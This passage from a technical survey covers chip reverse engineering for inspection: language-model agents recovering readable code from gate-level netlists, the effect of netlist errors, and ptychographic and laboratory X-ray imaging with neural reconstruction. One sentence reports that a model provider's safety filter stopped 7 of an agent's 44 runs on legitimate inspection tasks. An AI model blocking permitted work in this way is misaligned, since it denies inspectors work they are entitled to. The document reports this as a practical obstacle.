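Some of the circuits are public, so a model might have memorized the original code. To test this, Efe and colleagues changed the behaviour of the serial interface in four places. Given the whole netlist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered the original in four of five attempts but never recovered the modified version. With LOCA, the weaker Haiku model recovered the modified version in all three runs, so LOCA's success there did not depend on memorized code.

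*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits without storage elements. Its model chooses analysis tools, proposes a formula and revises it when a test fails. In one circuit, a sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512. The model identified the sum as a signed ten-bit number, whose highest value is 511. RTLREX recovered readable code for all 30 netlists from a 2022 contest and proved it correct, while the best earlier method had recovered 26. It also produced readable arithmetic for 80 of 100 complete tables of inputs and outputs, and only bit-level logic for the other 20.

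One of the contest netlists has 830 input bits, so testing every combination is impossible. For such cases, RTLREX turns groups of gates into algebra. A half adder, for instance, adds two bits *a* and *b* and outputs a sum bit *s* and a carry bit *c*. Treating the bits as the numbers 0 and 1 gives

`s = a + b − 2ab`, `c = ab`, and therefore `s + 2c = a + b`.

The checker uses many such identities to simplify the difference between the netlist and the proposed code. If the difference reduces to zero, the two are equivalent.

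An inspector may also have a written specification but no reference layout or netlist. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on an original circuit of 2,072 cells with eight planted defects. The agents had to write a test that accepts the correct design and rejects faulty versions, and to demonstrate each defect separately. GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in 9 of 14 valid runs starting from the netlist and in 2 of 4 starting from a layout file. It wrote its own software to trace the wires in the layout, which increased the number of steps by about 27 percent.

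Success in this test doesn't show that the agent understood the circuit. After Zhou and colleagues reworded the task, the share of its commands that analysed the netlist fell from 33 to 2 percent, yet the pass rate hardly changed. The agent mostly wrote its own model from the specification and compared it with the netlist in simulation. This is a sensible way to find ordinary defects, but it could easily miss a Trojan triggered by a rare input. In 26 of the 29 failed runs by the study's two agents, the agent missed at least one of ten additional faulty versions kept for scoring.

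The agents were also told how many defects to look for, whereas an inspector doesn't know whether there are any. The model provider's safety filter stopped 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs on these tasks, which would be a problem for a legitimate inspector too.

In a separate trial, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered the design of a small accelerator from its layout file in under ten minutes. The circuit has about 1,900 gates and computes softmax, a function common in AI models. The recovered code matched the original in more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. The input was a clean layout file from an open 7 nm design kit, not microscope images.

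### What happens if the netlist contains errors

LOCA treats the netlist as the specification, so if a connection in it is wrong, the proof will confirm code with the same mistake. Wrongly identified gates are no easier to notice. When Efe and colleagues deliberately mislabeled gates, a model still produced compact code from some of the wrong circuits, so compact code is not evidence that the netlist is correct.

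The fault rates estimated from SAMSEM's best results, 3 to 7 percent of connections, are far too high for these methods. At 3 percent, a block with 100 connections has about a 5 percent chance of having no faults, and at 7 percent the chance is below 0.1 percent. Assuming roughly one connection per gate, a netlist as large as the largest success in LOCA's final version would need a fault rate of about 0.014 percent to have an even chance of having no faults.

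Language models may help to repair such netlists. In another HWRE-Bench task, an agent received the specification and a netlist with eight defects. DeepSeek-flash repaired all eight in 24 of 34 valid runs, and in the other ten it missed one or both of the same two defects. However, these were design faults rather than opens and shorts from bad images. At the fault rates above, a netlist of this size would have about 60 to 145 faults, not eight, and without a specification the agent would have no description of the intended behaviour to work from.

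Regular structure can also help find errors. If 31 bits of a register follow one pattern and the last bit doesn't, the image of that bit is worth checking. In the softmax trial, the agent noticed that some nets had no driver, realised that its own software had left out a metal layer, and fixed the omission. But a deliberate change, such as a Trojan, can also break a pattern, and a program that automatically restored the pattern could erase the Trojan from the netlist. Karadağ and colleagues recommend testing methods on netlists with realistic artificial errors, which would show how well these checks work in practice.

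### What no netlist contains

**Firmware.** A processor's netlist shows how it executes instructions but not which instructions it will run. Those come from software, including the firmware that starts and manages the device. Firmware is often stored in rewritable memory, sometimes on another chip. If an AI chip relies on firmware to log its computations, even a perfect netlist won't show whether the log is accurate.

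The problem is greatest with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that users can configure to form almost any digital circuit. Most load their configuration from external memory each time they power on. Two physically identical FPGAs can therefore run different circuits, and an inspector needs the configuration file to tell them apart.

A netlist can include the circuits that read and write a memory without including its contents. Ordinary working memory loses its data when the power goes off, before anyone delayers the chip. Flash memory stores bits as trapped electric charge, which voltage contrast can sometimes reveal, but recovering them is a separate task from reconstructing the netlist. Read-only memory with contents fixed at the factory holds them in its physical layout, so a netlist can include them unless it represents the memory as a single block.

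Many chips contain fuses, one-time switches that the manufacturer or a customer sets after production. They can store keys, turn off faulty units or lock the debugging port. The netlist shows what each setting would do, but not which setting a particular chip has. Chips from the same wafer can have different settings, so taking one apart doesn't reveal the settings of another still in use.

**Analogue behaviour.** A gate-level netlist represents every signal as 0 or 1. On the chip, a signal is a voltage that takes time to change, and its behaviour depends on transistor sizes, doping, wire resistance and temperature. Clock generators, voltage regulators, sensors and high-speed links rely on these quantities. Two chips with the same netlist can therefore differ in speed, power consumption and lifetime. To simulate this behaviour, an analyst can measure many dimensions in the images but also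 needs information about the materials and the manufacturing process. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark excludes analogue layouts, and the other recent results with language models also apply only to digital logic.

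## Ptychographic X-ray imaging of chips

Delayering destroys the chip, but X-rays can reach the buried layers from outside. At energies of a few thousand electronvolts, they pass through tens of micrometres of silicon and metal, and their wavelength of about 0.2 nm is far smaller than the width of any wire. They penetrate well because they interact weakly with matter, but this also makes them hard to focus. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, no available X-ray lens can focus them well enough to resolve the smallest structures in a chip.

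Ptychography computes an image instead of forming it with a lens. Much of the work on chips comes from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The synchrotron accelerates electrons almost to the speed of light and bends their path with magnets, which makes them emit X-rays.

### From diffraction patterns to an image

The X-rays must be coherent, meaning that the waves stay in step across the beam, as in a laser pointer's light. Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, explain the principle with a slit. Coherent light passing through a slit forms bright and dark bands on a distant screen. Two tiny objects close together form a different pattern, which depends on the distance between them but not on where they are in the beam. When the objects are inside the slit, the two patterns interfere, and the combined pattern shifts if the objects move,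 so it contains information about their position as well as their spacing. In ptychography, a narrow beam replaces the slit, and the chip's wires and vias replace the objects.

The beam is usually a few micrometres wide at the sample. A stage moves the chip so that the beam hits each point in a grid. The points are closer together than the beam's width, so neighbouring spots overlap. At each point, a detector several metres behind the chip records the diffraction pattern.

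The detector counts photons, which gives the strength of the wave at each pixel but not its phase, which is its position in the cycle of peaks and troughs. Without the phase, a program can't calculate an image of the chip directly from the pattern. The overlap makes up for the missing phase because each part of the chip contributes to several patterns, and a single image has to account for all of them.

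The program starts with a guess at the chip and a guess at the beam. For each point on the grid, it then does the following:

1. It multiplies the beam by the part of the chip that the beam covers. This gives the wave that leaves the chip.
2. It calculates the wave that would arrive at the detector, using a Fourier transform.
3. It keeps the calculated phase at each pixel but replaces the calculated strength with the measured one: `corrected wave = √(photon count) · calculated wave / |calculated wave|`
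4. It transforms the corrected wave back to the chip and adjusts both guesses to fit it better.

The program repeats this for the whole grid until the calculated patterns agree with the measured ones. A mistake in one spot conflicts with the patterns from the neighbouring spots, so the repeated corrections gradually remove it.

Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe (2021), in *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-Ray Microscopy*, describe an early scan of a 110 nm chip designed at the institute. The team had thinned the chip to 10 micrometres by etching its back. The beam was 10 micrometres wide and moved in steps of about 3.5 micrometres. In 70 minutes it covered an area of 500 by 290 micrometres and produced almost 12,000 diffraction patterns. The image had a resolution of 40 nm, which is 250 times finer than the beam. Resolution depends on the widest angle at which the detector can still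 catch scattered X-rays, on how many photons it counts, and on how precisely the stage positions the sample. The beam width and step size don't limit it.

Holler and colleagues quote half-period resolution. A value of 40 nm means that the image can resolve 40 nm lines separated by 40 nm gaps, a pitch of 80 nm. The figure comparable to a chip's metal pitch is therefore twice the quoted resolution.

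### Why a flat chip is a difficult sample

A single image of this kind records the combined effect of everything along the beam's path, so the layers overlap and the image cannot show which layer a wire is in. Tomography separates the layers by combining images from many directions, as a hospital CT scanner does. Software works out which three-dimensional arrangement of material would produce all the images. For a complete result, the sample must turn through 180 degrees about an axis perpendicular to the beam.

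This works well for a cylinder, which is equally thick from every side, but not for a flat chip. If the beam meets a chip of thickness *t* at an angle α from the perpendicular, it has to pass through

`effective thickness = t / cos α`

The beam's path through a chip 20 micrometres thick is 40 micrometres long at a tilt of 60 degrees and 115 micrometres at 80 degrees. The beam would cross the full width of the die, which may be a centimetre, if the chip were edge-on.

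Levi and Aeppli put the penetration depth at about 30 micrometres. Silicon absorbs nearly two thirds of a 6,000-electronvolt beam within that distance, and copper absorbs more. Each further 30 micrometres of silicon absorbs the same share of what is left, so only about 2 percent of the beam gets through 115 micrometres, and almost nothing gets through a centimetre. The limit varies with the material and the beam energy. Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues (2020), in *LamNI*, give a limit of up to about 100 micrometres for ptychography at several thousand electronvolts. Higher-energy X-rays go deeper, but matter bends them less, which makes fine detail harder to record.

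Leaving out the steep angles creates a gap in the data, called the missing wedge, that distorts the volume and makes it sharper in some directions than in others. One solution is to image only a narrow pillar cut from the chip. The other is laminography, which tilts the rotation axis.

In laminography the chip turns about an axis perpendicular to its surface, like a record on a turntable, and the beam passes through it at a slant, so the beam's path through the chip is the same length at every rotation angle. In the instrument that Holler and colleagues built, the angle between beam and axis is 61 degrees, so the beam passes through about 41 micrometres of a chip 20 micrometres thick. The chip can be as wide as the stage's range of travel, which is 12 millimetres in each direction.

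Laminography requires images from a full 360 degrees and still leaves a cone of missing data. The cone is smaller than a missing wedge, but it affects the vertical direction, which separates one metal layer from the next. Software can fill in part of the gap by assuming that the chip consists of a few materials with sharp boundaries between them. The supplement to *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2019) shows that the vertical resolution is still worse than the horizontal.

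Both methods need an extremely precise stage. In the laminography instrument, lasers measure the chip's position relative to the optics that shape the beam, and the chip stays in place to within about 1 nm while the detector records. In a test scan, the positions of the spots were still off by about 4 nm, which the reconstruction software could estimate and correct.

### A pillar from a 22 nm processor

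The first well-known chip experiment used tomography. The team bought an Intel Pentium G3260, a 22 nm processor, for about $50 and removed its packaging. They cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide and rotated it in the beam, scanning it with overlapping spots 2 micrometres wide. The detector stood about 7 metres away.

The results appeared in 2017 in *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, which reports a resolution of 14.6 nm in all directions. Robinson (2017) notes in *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* that the narrowest lines in the published image are about 45 nm wide, roughly three times the resolution. The volume showed all the connections in every layer, down to the transistors. It also showed details that no layout file would include, such as imperfect connections between layers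 and rough edges on the copper. The team also imaged a chip of known design so they could compare the image with the design.

"Non-destructive" in the title refers only to the measurement. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* acknowledges that the preparation is destructive and separates the region from its surroundings. The preparation also requires the analyst to choose the region before taking any X-ray images. For an inspector, this pillar has much the same drawback as a delayered sample, and it covers a far smaller area.

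### Laminography of a 16 nm chip

In the 2019 experiment, the team mounted a whole chip, so they did not need a pillar. The sample was a general-purpose logic chip, 2.5 millimetres on each side, made at the 16 nm node. The scan removed no material, but the team had already polished the silicon underneath the circuit to a thickness of 20 micrometres, which removed most of the chip's silicon.

The team first made a coarse overview and used it to choose a region for a finer scan. They had also cut a pillar from the same kind of chip and imaged it by tomography for comparison. The supplement to the 2019 paper gives the settings for all three measurements. The last column is the number of images multiplied by the time per image.

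| Scan | Area | Images | Patterns per image | Time per image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview, laminography | 300 × 300 micrometres | 300 | 875 | 350 seconds | 29 hours |
| Close-up, laminography | 40 micrometres across | 2,872 | 485 | 67 seconds | 53 hours |
| Pillar, tomography | 10 micrometres across | 914 | 328 | 90 seconds | 23 hours |

The published times for the two laminography scans are slightly longer, at 30 and 60 hours. The overview had a resolution of 500 nm, while the close-up reached 18.9 nm and showed the wiring down to the lowest layer. As a half-period resolution, 18.9 nm corresponds to a pitch of about 38 nm. That is well below the pitch of most wires in the chips discussed here, but slightly too coarse for the 36 nm-pitch wiring at the bottom of chips made with Intel's 10 nm process.

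The team also tested whether software could use such a volume to check a chip against its design. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) describes how they replaced a small part of the metal 1 pattern in the layout file with a fake one. The software compared the file with the X-ray data and located the discrepancy. It could also detect places where the file showed no metal at all. The test shows that the comparison works on a small area. As in the red-team study, the flaw was in the design file and not in the chip, but this test gives only examples, with no count of missed changes or false alarms.

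*Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging* (Woo, 2020), an article about the experiment, quotes outside specialists who were mostly positive. Abt, of TechInsights, expected the method to be most useful when samples are scarce, for example when only a few copies remain of an old chip whose design files have been lost. Deng, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, pointed out that the method depends on a powerful X-ray source such as a synchrotron. More than a dozen such sources exist worldwide, but one may not always be available.

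### The price of finer detail

Improving on 18.9 nm takes many more photons. For samples that absorb little of the beam, the number of photons needed to image a given volume grows as the inverse fourth power of the resolution (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023, *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*), so halving the size of the smallest visible detail takes sixteen times as many. This factor is the product of two effects. A detail half as wide has a quarter of the area, so the beam must be four times as intense for the same number of photons to pass through it. The detail is also half as thick, so it alters the wave half as much, and detecting an effect half as strong against random noise takes another four times as many photons.

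Holler and colleagues use this law to predict that 10,000 times as many usable photons would improve the resolution from 19 nm to 2 nm in the same measurement time. The law itself gives a slightly smaller factor of (19/2)⁴, or about 8,100. Brighter synchrotrons would provide a factor of 100, using a wider range of wavelengths a factor of 10, and shaping the beam with mirrors another factor of 10. The mirrors would replace a zone plate, a disc of fine rings that acts as a lens but wastes much of the light. They note that radiation damage could limit the resolution before it reaches 2 nm.

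The law gives the minimum number of photons but not the total imaging time. The 2019 overview was 26 times coarser than the close-up and needed only a tiny fraction of the photons per cubic micrometre. It still took half as long as the close-up, probably because much of the time was spent moving the chip and recording diffraction patterns. More light would not have made the overview much faster.

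The other law concerns depth of field, the range of depths over which the whole sample appears sharp. It shrinks with the square of the resolution. A detail of width *a* spreads a wave of wavelength λ by an angle of about λ/*a*. After travelling a further distance *z* through the sample, the wave has spread sideways by about λ*z*/*a*. Ordinary tomography treats X-rays as straight lines, which is accurate only as long as this spread is smaller than the detail itself:

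`λz/a < a`, or `z < a²/λ`

Levine and colleagues express the same condition by requiring the Fresnel number, *a*²/(λ*z*), to be above 1. In practice the permitted depth can be several times larger or smaller, depending on how much blur is acceptable, but it is still proportional to *a*².

In the 2019 close-up, the layers of interest were about 4 micrometres thick. Holler and colleagues estimated that depth of field would limit the resolution to 12 nm, so it was not yet the main obstacle. At a resolution of 4 nm, three times finer, the sample could be only one ninth as thick, or about 0.45 micrometres. That is too thin to contain all the metal layers of a modern chip.

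### Four nanometres in a 7 nm processor

After 2017, the resolution of the team's tomography improved by only 1 or 2 nm, despite better equipment and software. In 2021 they set out to find the cause, and first noticed that shorter exposures produced sharper diffraction patterns. This meant that the beam was wobbling slightly and blurring the pattern during long exposures. But short exposures contained too few photons to reconstruct the chip.

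Burst ptychography reduces the blur caused by beam movement during long exposures. A faster detector allowed the team to replace each long exposure with many short ones at the same point, using the same total number of photons. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, by Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, reports exposure times of a few milliseconds. Software then estimates where the beam was in each frame and adds together the frames in which it was in the same place, so each sum has enough photons and little blur. In their test on a chip, the beam had moved by about 20 nm, five times the target resolution.

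The usual alternative, mixed-state ptychography, tries to work out the movement from a single blurred pattern. Burst ptychography measures the movement directly, which simplifies the calculation but produces far more data, and each frame is very noisy. Holler said in Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) that the burst technique could improve the resolution at essentially any existing ptychography station with enough computing power.

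The team dealt with the shallow depth of field by combining the images with back-propagation instead of back-projection, the method used in ordinary tomography. Back-projection spreads each image back through the volume along straight lines, and the structure emerges where the lines from different directions agree. Back-propagation calculates how the wave changes as it travels and adjusts the image for each depth. The method came from optical microscopy, where light waves spread much more than X-rays do. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports that it increases the usable depth at least tenfold, even for chips, whose metal scatters X-rays strongly. A tenfold increase would raise the limit from about 0.45 to 4.5 micrometres, close to the width of the sample.

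That sample was again a pillar, a cylinder less than 5 micrometres wide that the team cut from a commercial processor with a focused ion beam and mounted on a pin. eeNews Europe's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record* identifies the processor, which was made at the 7 nm node, as an AMD chip. Data collection took 40 hours. The volume had a resolution of 4 nm, a record at the time, and showed individual transistors as well as the wiring. An 18 nm wire, about the narrowest in Intel's 10 nm process, would be four or five resolution elements wide in such an image.

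The instrument recorded 14,000 resolution elements per second, 170 times as many as earlier work at the highest resolutions. Over 40 hours, that is about 2 billion elements. If each is a cube with 4 nm sides, together they fill about 130 cubic micrometres, which matches a cylinder 5 micrometres wide and 6 to 7 micrometres high. The 2019 close-up covered about 5,000 cubic micrometres in 60 hours, so the 2024 experiment imaged about one twenty-sixth as much volume per hour. The fourth-power law alone implies about one five-hundredth, so better use of the beam and the detector made up for a factor of nearly 20. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different geometries, but it suggests that the method has improved considerably apart from any increase in brightness.

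The experiment with the finer detail again imaged a pillar cut from the chip. At least among these three experiments, the finest image of a chip prepared for laminography is still several times coarser than the finest image of a pillar.

### Brighter sources and better scan plans

Several synchrotrons have been rebuilt to produce much more coherent light. The Swiss Light Source was undergoing such an upgrade when the 2024 results appeared, with completion planned for 2025. Physics Today reports that the brighter beam could in theory cut data collection from 40 hours to one. A scan that short would leave less time for moving the sample and reading out the detector.

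Nikitin, Mittone and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope*, used the extra light from the completed upgrade of Argonne's Advanced Photon Source to image a circuit 2 millimetres on each side. They took 1,200 images over a full turn, each with an exposure of a twentieth of a second, so the scan took about a minute. The scan covered an area of 20 by 20 micrometres and resolved features of about 50 nm.

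The Argonne microscope forms its images with a zone plate and records the whole field at once, so unlike ptychography it doesn't have to scan the beam across the sample. Scaling the 60-hour close-up of 2019 to the same area and resolution with the fourth-power law gives about 23 minutes, so the Argonne scan was roughly twenty times faster. But its resolution of 50 nm is too coarse for the lower metal layers of recent chips. Nikitin and colleagues have a higher-resolution lens but have not yet tested it with laminography on the upgraded source. Aligning each sample by hand took much longer than scanning it, and radiation and heat damaged some samples during the alignment.

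Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography*, reached a resolution below 8 nm at China's new High Energy Photon Source, using mirrors instead of a zone plate. Mirrors lose less light and focus X-rays of every energy at the same point, but images made with them had previously been limited to resolutions of tens of nanometres. Holler and colleagues had expected mirrors to provide one of their factors of ten, so this result supports part of their forecast.

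The improvement also depended on software. Dong and colleagues' program simultaneously corrects for random variation in the photon counts, imperfect coherence and errors in the beam's position. It needs only about a tenth as much graphics-processor memory as conventional methods, which matters for large scans. But the sample was a Siemens star, a flat test chart with spokes that narrow towards the centre, and the image was two-dimensional. The experiment therefore avoided the problems of depth of field, rotation and overlapping layers that would arise in imaging a chip.

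*BeST*, published in November 2026, reconstructed a region of an STM32 microcontroller made at the 40 nm node. The region was thinned from the back of the die and imaged at PETRA III, a synchrotron in Hamburg. Most programs first reconstruct an image for each angle and then combine the images into a volume. *BeST* instead represents the volume as up to 160 million small, soft-edged blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the diffraction patterns directly. The reconstruction has voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, 8.8 nm on each side. Its resolution can be coarser than that, as in the 2019 close-up, which had 13 nm voxels and a resolution of 18.9 nm.

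Researchers are also trying to collect less data. A chip is far more regular than most samples, with flat layers in which the wires mainly run in a few directions. Some viewing angles therefore provide more useful information than others, and concentrating on those could make the scan faster and reduce the chip's radiation dose. Aidukas and colleagues announced such scan plans in 2025, along with a way to adjust the settings for each angle, but gave no figures for the time saved. Holler and colleagues had already suggested using the design file and knowledge of the manufacturing process to reduce the number of images. An inspector would have to be careful, because a program that fills gaps in the data from the design file could also fill in a missing wire or leave out an added one.

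AI can now make some of these choices during the experiment. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports that an AI agent at Argonne, given the task in ordinary language by researchers, found the boundary between two regions of a semiconductor chip by examining live ptychographic images and deciding where to scan next. This could save time at synchrotrons, where visiting teams have limited hours and may spend a large part of them searching for the right spot. However, finding a boundary is much simpler than following wires, and the agent does not reduce the number of photons needed once it has found the right spot.

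### From an X-ray volume to a netlist

None of these experiments produced a gate-level netlist, though *Chip Scan* came closest. Holler and colleagues took a horizontal slice through part of metal 1 in the 16 nm chip, separated metal from insulation with an automatic threshold, and cleaned up the result. The connections in that piece matched the layout file. They describe this as a first step toward converting X-ray volumes into layout files and circuit diagrams. To complete the conversion, software would have to do the same for every metal layer, find the vias between them, and identify the gates below.

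An X-ray volume avoids some problems that delayering causes. All the layers come from the same sample and are already aligned, and no polishing has smeared copper between the wires. An analyst who doubts a connection can scan it again. However, programs such as SAMSEM were trained on electron-microscope images, and an X-ray volume differs from these at least as much as one chip's images differ from another's. The missing cone also causes vertical blur, which could make vias and thin insulating layers especially difficult.

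Holler and colleagues suggest using X-ray fluorescence to tell the two types of transistor apart. Atoms struck by X-rays emit X-rays at energies characteristic of their element, so a detector could in principle identify the dopants in each transistor. They propose this as a future use of the same microscope and show no results.

A small circuit would fit in the area covered by the 2019 close-up. At the density of the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues examined, a circle 40 micrometres across would contain about 1,900 cells, and the Mifare cipher that Nohl and colleagues recovered amounts to only about 400 NAND gates. The 2024 cylinder is much less suitable. At the density of advanced chips, which is more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a circle 5 micrometres wide would contain about 2,000 transistors, enough for about 500 two-input NAND gates. But many of their wires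 would end at the edge of the cylinder, where the ion beam had cut them, and even a perfect image could not show what they had been connected to.

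## Laboratory X-ray sources and reconstruction by neural networks

The X-ray scans described so far all used synchrotrons, where time is scarce, and several of the most detailed scans took more than a day. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built an X-ray instrument that fits in an ordinary laboratory, but it can't yet resolve the fine wiring of modern chips. Other groups use neural networks to reconstruct a chip from a small fraction of the usual measurements. This saves a great deal of time, but the networks rely partly on what chips normally look like, which is a risk for an inspector looking for an abnormal one.

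### An X-ray source on the back of the chip

An instrument that records X-ray shadows needs a source about as small as the details it has to show, because a larger source blurs the shadows. A source this small normally emits too few X-rays, so most imaging at this scale takes place at synchrotrons. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2024) describes how the NIST instrument creates its source within micrometres of the circuit.

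The team thins the silicon on the back of the chip to about 8.5 micrometres and coats it with a platinum film 100 nm thick. An electron microscope focuses its beam on the film, and the platinum emits X-rays from a spot about 100 nm wide. The X-rays spread out through the silicon and the circuit, where copper absorbs more of them than the insulation does, and a detector on the far side records the shadow. The stage moves the chip so that the beam strikes a grid of points, then tilts the chip and repeats the scan. Software combines the shadows into a three-dimensional image.

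The instrument needs no X-ray lens, because the shadow grows as the X-rays spread:

`magnification = distance from source to detector / distance from source to circuit`

In the latest version, these distances are 256 millimetres and about 10 micrometres, which gives a magnification of about 25,000. A detector pixel 75 micrometres wide then corresponds to 3 nm on the chip.

Some electrons pass through the platinum into the silicon and the circuit and produce X-rays over a wider area, which blurs the shadow. The original detector could reject many of these stray X-rays because it measured the energy of each photon. It had 240 superconducting sensors, cooled to a fraction of a degree above absolute zero. A photon warms a sensor slightly, and the resulting jump in electrical resistance shows the photon's energy. According to simulations, 87 percent of the photons detected in the energy band around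 platinum's characteristic emission came from the platinum film. But the sensors covered a small area and collected only about 1,100 photons a second in that band.

Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, replaced them with a commercial photon-counting camera with more than four million pixels. They scanned the same region of a 130 nm chip, about 1,200 cubic micrometres, in just over 10 hours instead of about 240. They also collected 40 times more photons and reported an overall speedup of 800 times, close to the 850 that Nakamura and colleagues had predicted for such a camera. They achieved a resolution of 75 to 80 nm, for which less than two hours of the data would have been enough. Commercial laboratory instruments typically resolve 300 nm to 1 micrometre.

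Unlike cutting out a pillar, this method leaves the circuit around the scanned region in place, and the team can scan the sample again. However, preparing the sample removed part of the circuit, leaving only three wiring layers and three via layers. The resolution is also about 1.6 times coarser in depth than across the chip because the scan covers a limited range of angles.

Levine and colleagues had checked the earlier, slower scan against the design file. The wiring matched, but the scan also showed a regular grid of metal squares, each about 0.7 micrometres wide, that the file did not contain. The factory adds these squares to keep the metal density even, which helps with polishing. An inspector comparing a chip with its original design file would therefore find many harmless additions, and would need either the factory's final layout or a reliable way to recognise the filler.

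### The distance to modern wiring

The finest wires in the scanned chip are 160 nm wide. Fonseca and colleagues expect the present instrument to resolve features down to about 75 nm, but the narrowest wires in Intel's 10 nm process are about 18 nm wide. One of their measurements counts resolution as a full pitch instead of half a pitch. Even by this more generous measure, the instrument could resolve only a 77 nm pitch, about twice the 36 nm pitch of Intel's finest wiring. The instrument might image a few of the upper layers of such a chip, but not the layers that link neighbouring cells.

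Scanning time grows at least as the inverse sixth power of the resolution. The fourth-power law for photons applies here too, and Levine and colleagues note that shrinking an X-ray source usually reduces its output at least as fast as the square of its size. Going from 75 to 18 nm would multiply the scanning time by about 5,000, so a region that now needs two hours would take more than a year.

Better hardware could recover some of this. Nakamura and colleagues point to electron sources with currents of about a microampere, roughly a hundred times the current they used, and Fonseca and colleagues expect an upgraded source to improve the resolution by a factor of two. At finer scales the platinum film has to be thinner, so it stops fewer electrons and a larger share of the X-rays comes from elsewhere. The fast camera is also much worse than the superconducting detector at sorting photons by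 energy. One proposed solution is to replace the film with tiny metal dots, which emit their characteristic X-rays only from the small area each dot covers, however wide the electron beam is.

Because of diffraction, the shadows of features narrower than about 35 nm do not follow straight lines in this geometry, although the reconstruction software assumes they do. In 2025, Levine obtained a patent on a reconstruction method that accounts for diffraction.

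### Reconstructing a chip from fewer angles

A three-dimensional scan normally needs images from hundreds or thousands of angles. With fewer, many volumes fit the data, and the software must choose between them using a prior, which is a rule for favouring some volumes over others. NIST's software uses a simple prior that penalises abrupt changes in density between neighbouring points. A neural network can learn a much more specific prior from examples, for instance that wires run straight, keep to standard widths and lie in flat layers.

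Even the simple prior caused the reconstruction to merge some neighbouring vias in the lowest via layer, because it penalises density that varies over short distances, as it does in that layer. A netlist program could record such a merger as a short circuit.

In *Physics-assisted Generative Adversarial Network for X-Ray Tomography*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2022) tested learned priors on simulated circuits. Their program first calculates the most likely volume from the geometry of the scan and the random variation in photon counts, and a network then improves it. With few angles, this method needed fewer photons to reach a given error rate than networks that made less use of the physics. A comparison with objects whose points were random and unrelated to one another supports the explanation that the network reduces the number of photons needed by using the regularity of circuits.

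In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used ptychography at Argonne's synchrotron to scan a 25 by 93 micrometre region of a 16 nm chip from 349 angles. They computed a reference volume from all the angles by conventional means, then trained a network on one part of the region and tested it on another.

The program begins with a quick, poor estimate. It runs only two rounds of ptychographic reconstruction for each angle, divides the chip's depth into five slices and averages the results over all angles. The layers blur together in this estimate. A three-dimensional version of U-Net then turns the five slices into a volume with 280 layers. The "attention" in the method's name is a mechanism that lets the network use information from every depth when it reconstructs each layer.

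With this method, 29 angles within about 17 degrees of the perpendicular gave a result comparable to a conventional reconstruction from all 349. The total time for the test region fell from 68 hours to 38 minutes, mostly because computing took less time. The region's share of the scanning time fell from about 2.2 hours to 11 minutes. This twelvefold reduction matters more, since a laboratory can add processors more easily than it can get more synchrotron time.

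A second method, ptycho-laminography with self-supervised learning, needs no training examples. Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits*, used measurements from the laminography instrument at the Swiss Light Source. The network starts with random parameters and receives random noise as its input. Its output is a volume *x*, and the program adjusts the network's parameters to minimise

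`½ Σ |H(n)·x − y(n)|² + λ · TV(x)`

Here y(n) is the image measured at angle n, filtered to bring out fine detail, and H(n) calculates the image that the volume would produce at that angle. The first term measures the difference between these two images. TV, or total variation, adds up the changes in density between neighbouring points, so the second term favours uniform areas with few boundaries. The network's structure acts as another prior, because the network produces regular shapes more readily than noise.

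| | Attentional ptycho-tomography | Self-supervised ptycho-laminography |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Other parts of the same chip | None |
| Angles | 29 instead of 349 | 125 instead of 2,000 |
| Scanning time | 11 minutes instead of 2.2 hours | 42 minutes instead of 11.1 hours |
| Scanning and computing | 38 minutes instead of 68 hours | 1.6 hours instead of 15.4 hours |
| Voxel width | 14 nm | 27 nm |

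The computing time in the last column covers only a small part of the scanned area, a square 4.4 micrometres on each side.

Both studies report the bit-error rate, which is the share of voxels whose label (metal or not metal) differs from the reference. Both studies also measure how closely the densities correlate, and the tomography study adds the Dice score and a measure of visual similarity. Like pixel accuracy, these scores do not measure how many connections are wrong.

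The references are imperfect too. Neither study scored its result against a design file, and both left out layers in which the reference was ambiguous. The tomography study made its reference from images that another network, trained on images of similar circuits, had already sharpened. The scores therefore measure how well a network reproduces a conventional reconstruction, which may differ from the chip. In the laminography study, Kang and colleagues report that their network filled the missing cone better than the reference did, but they had no independent record of the chip to check the result against.

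Leaving out most of the angles also discards most of the photons. If the number of photons limited the resolution, the fourth-power law implies that using one sixteenth of them doubles the size of the smallest visible detail. Any finer detail has to come from the prior.

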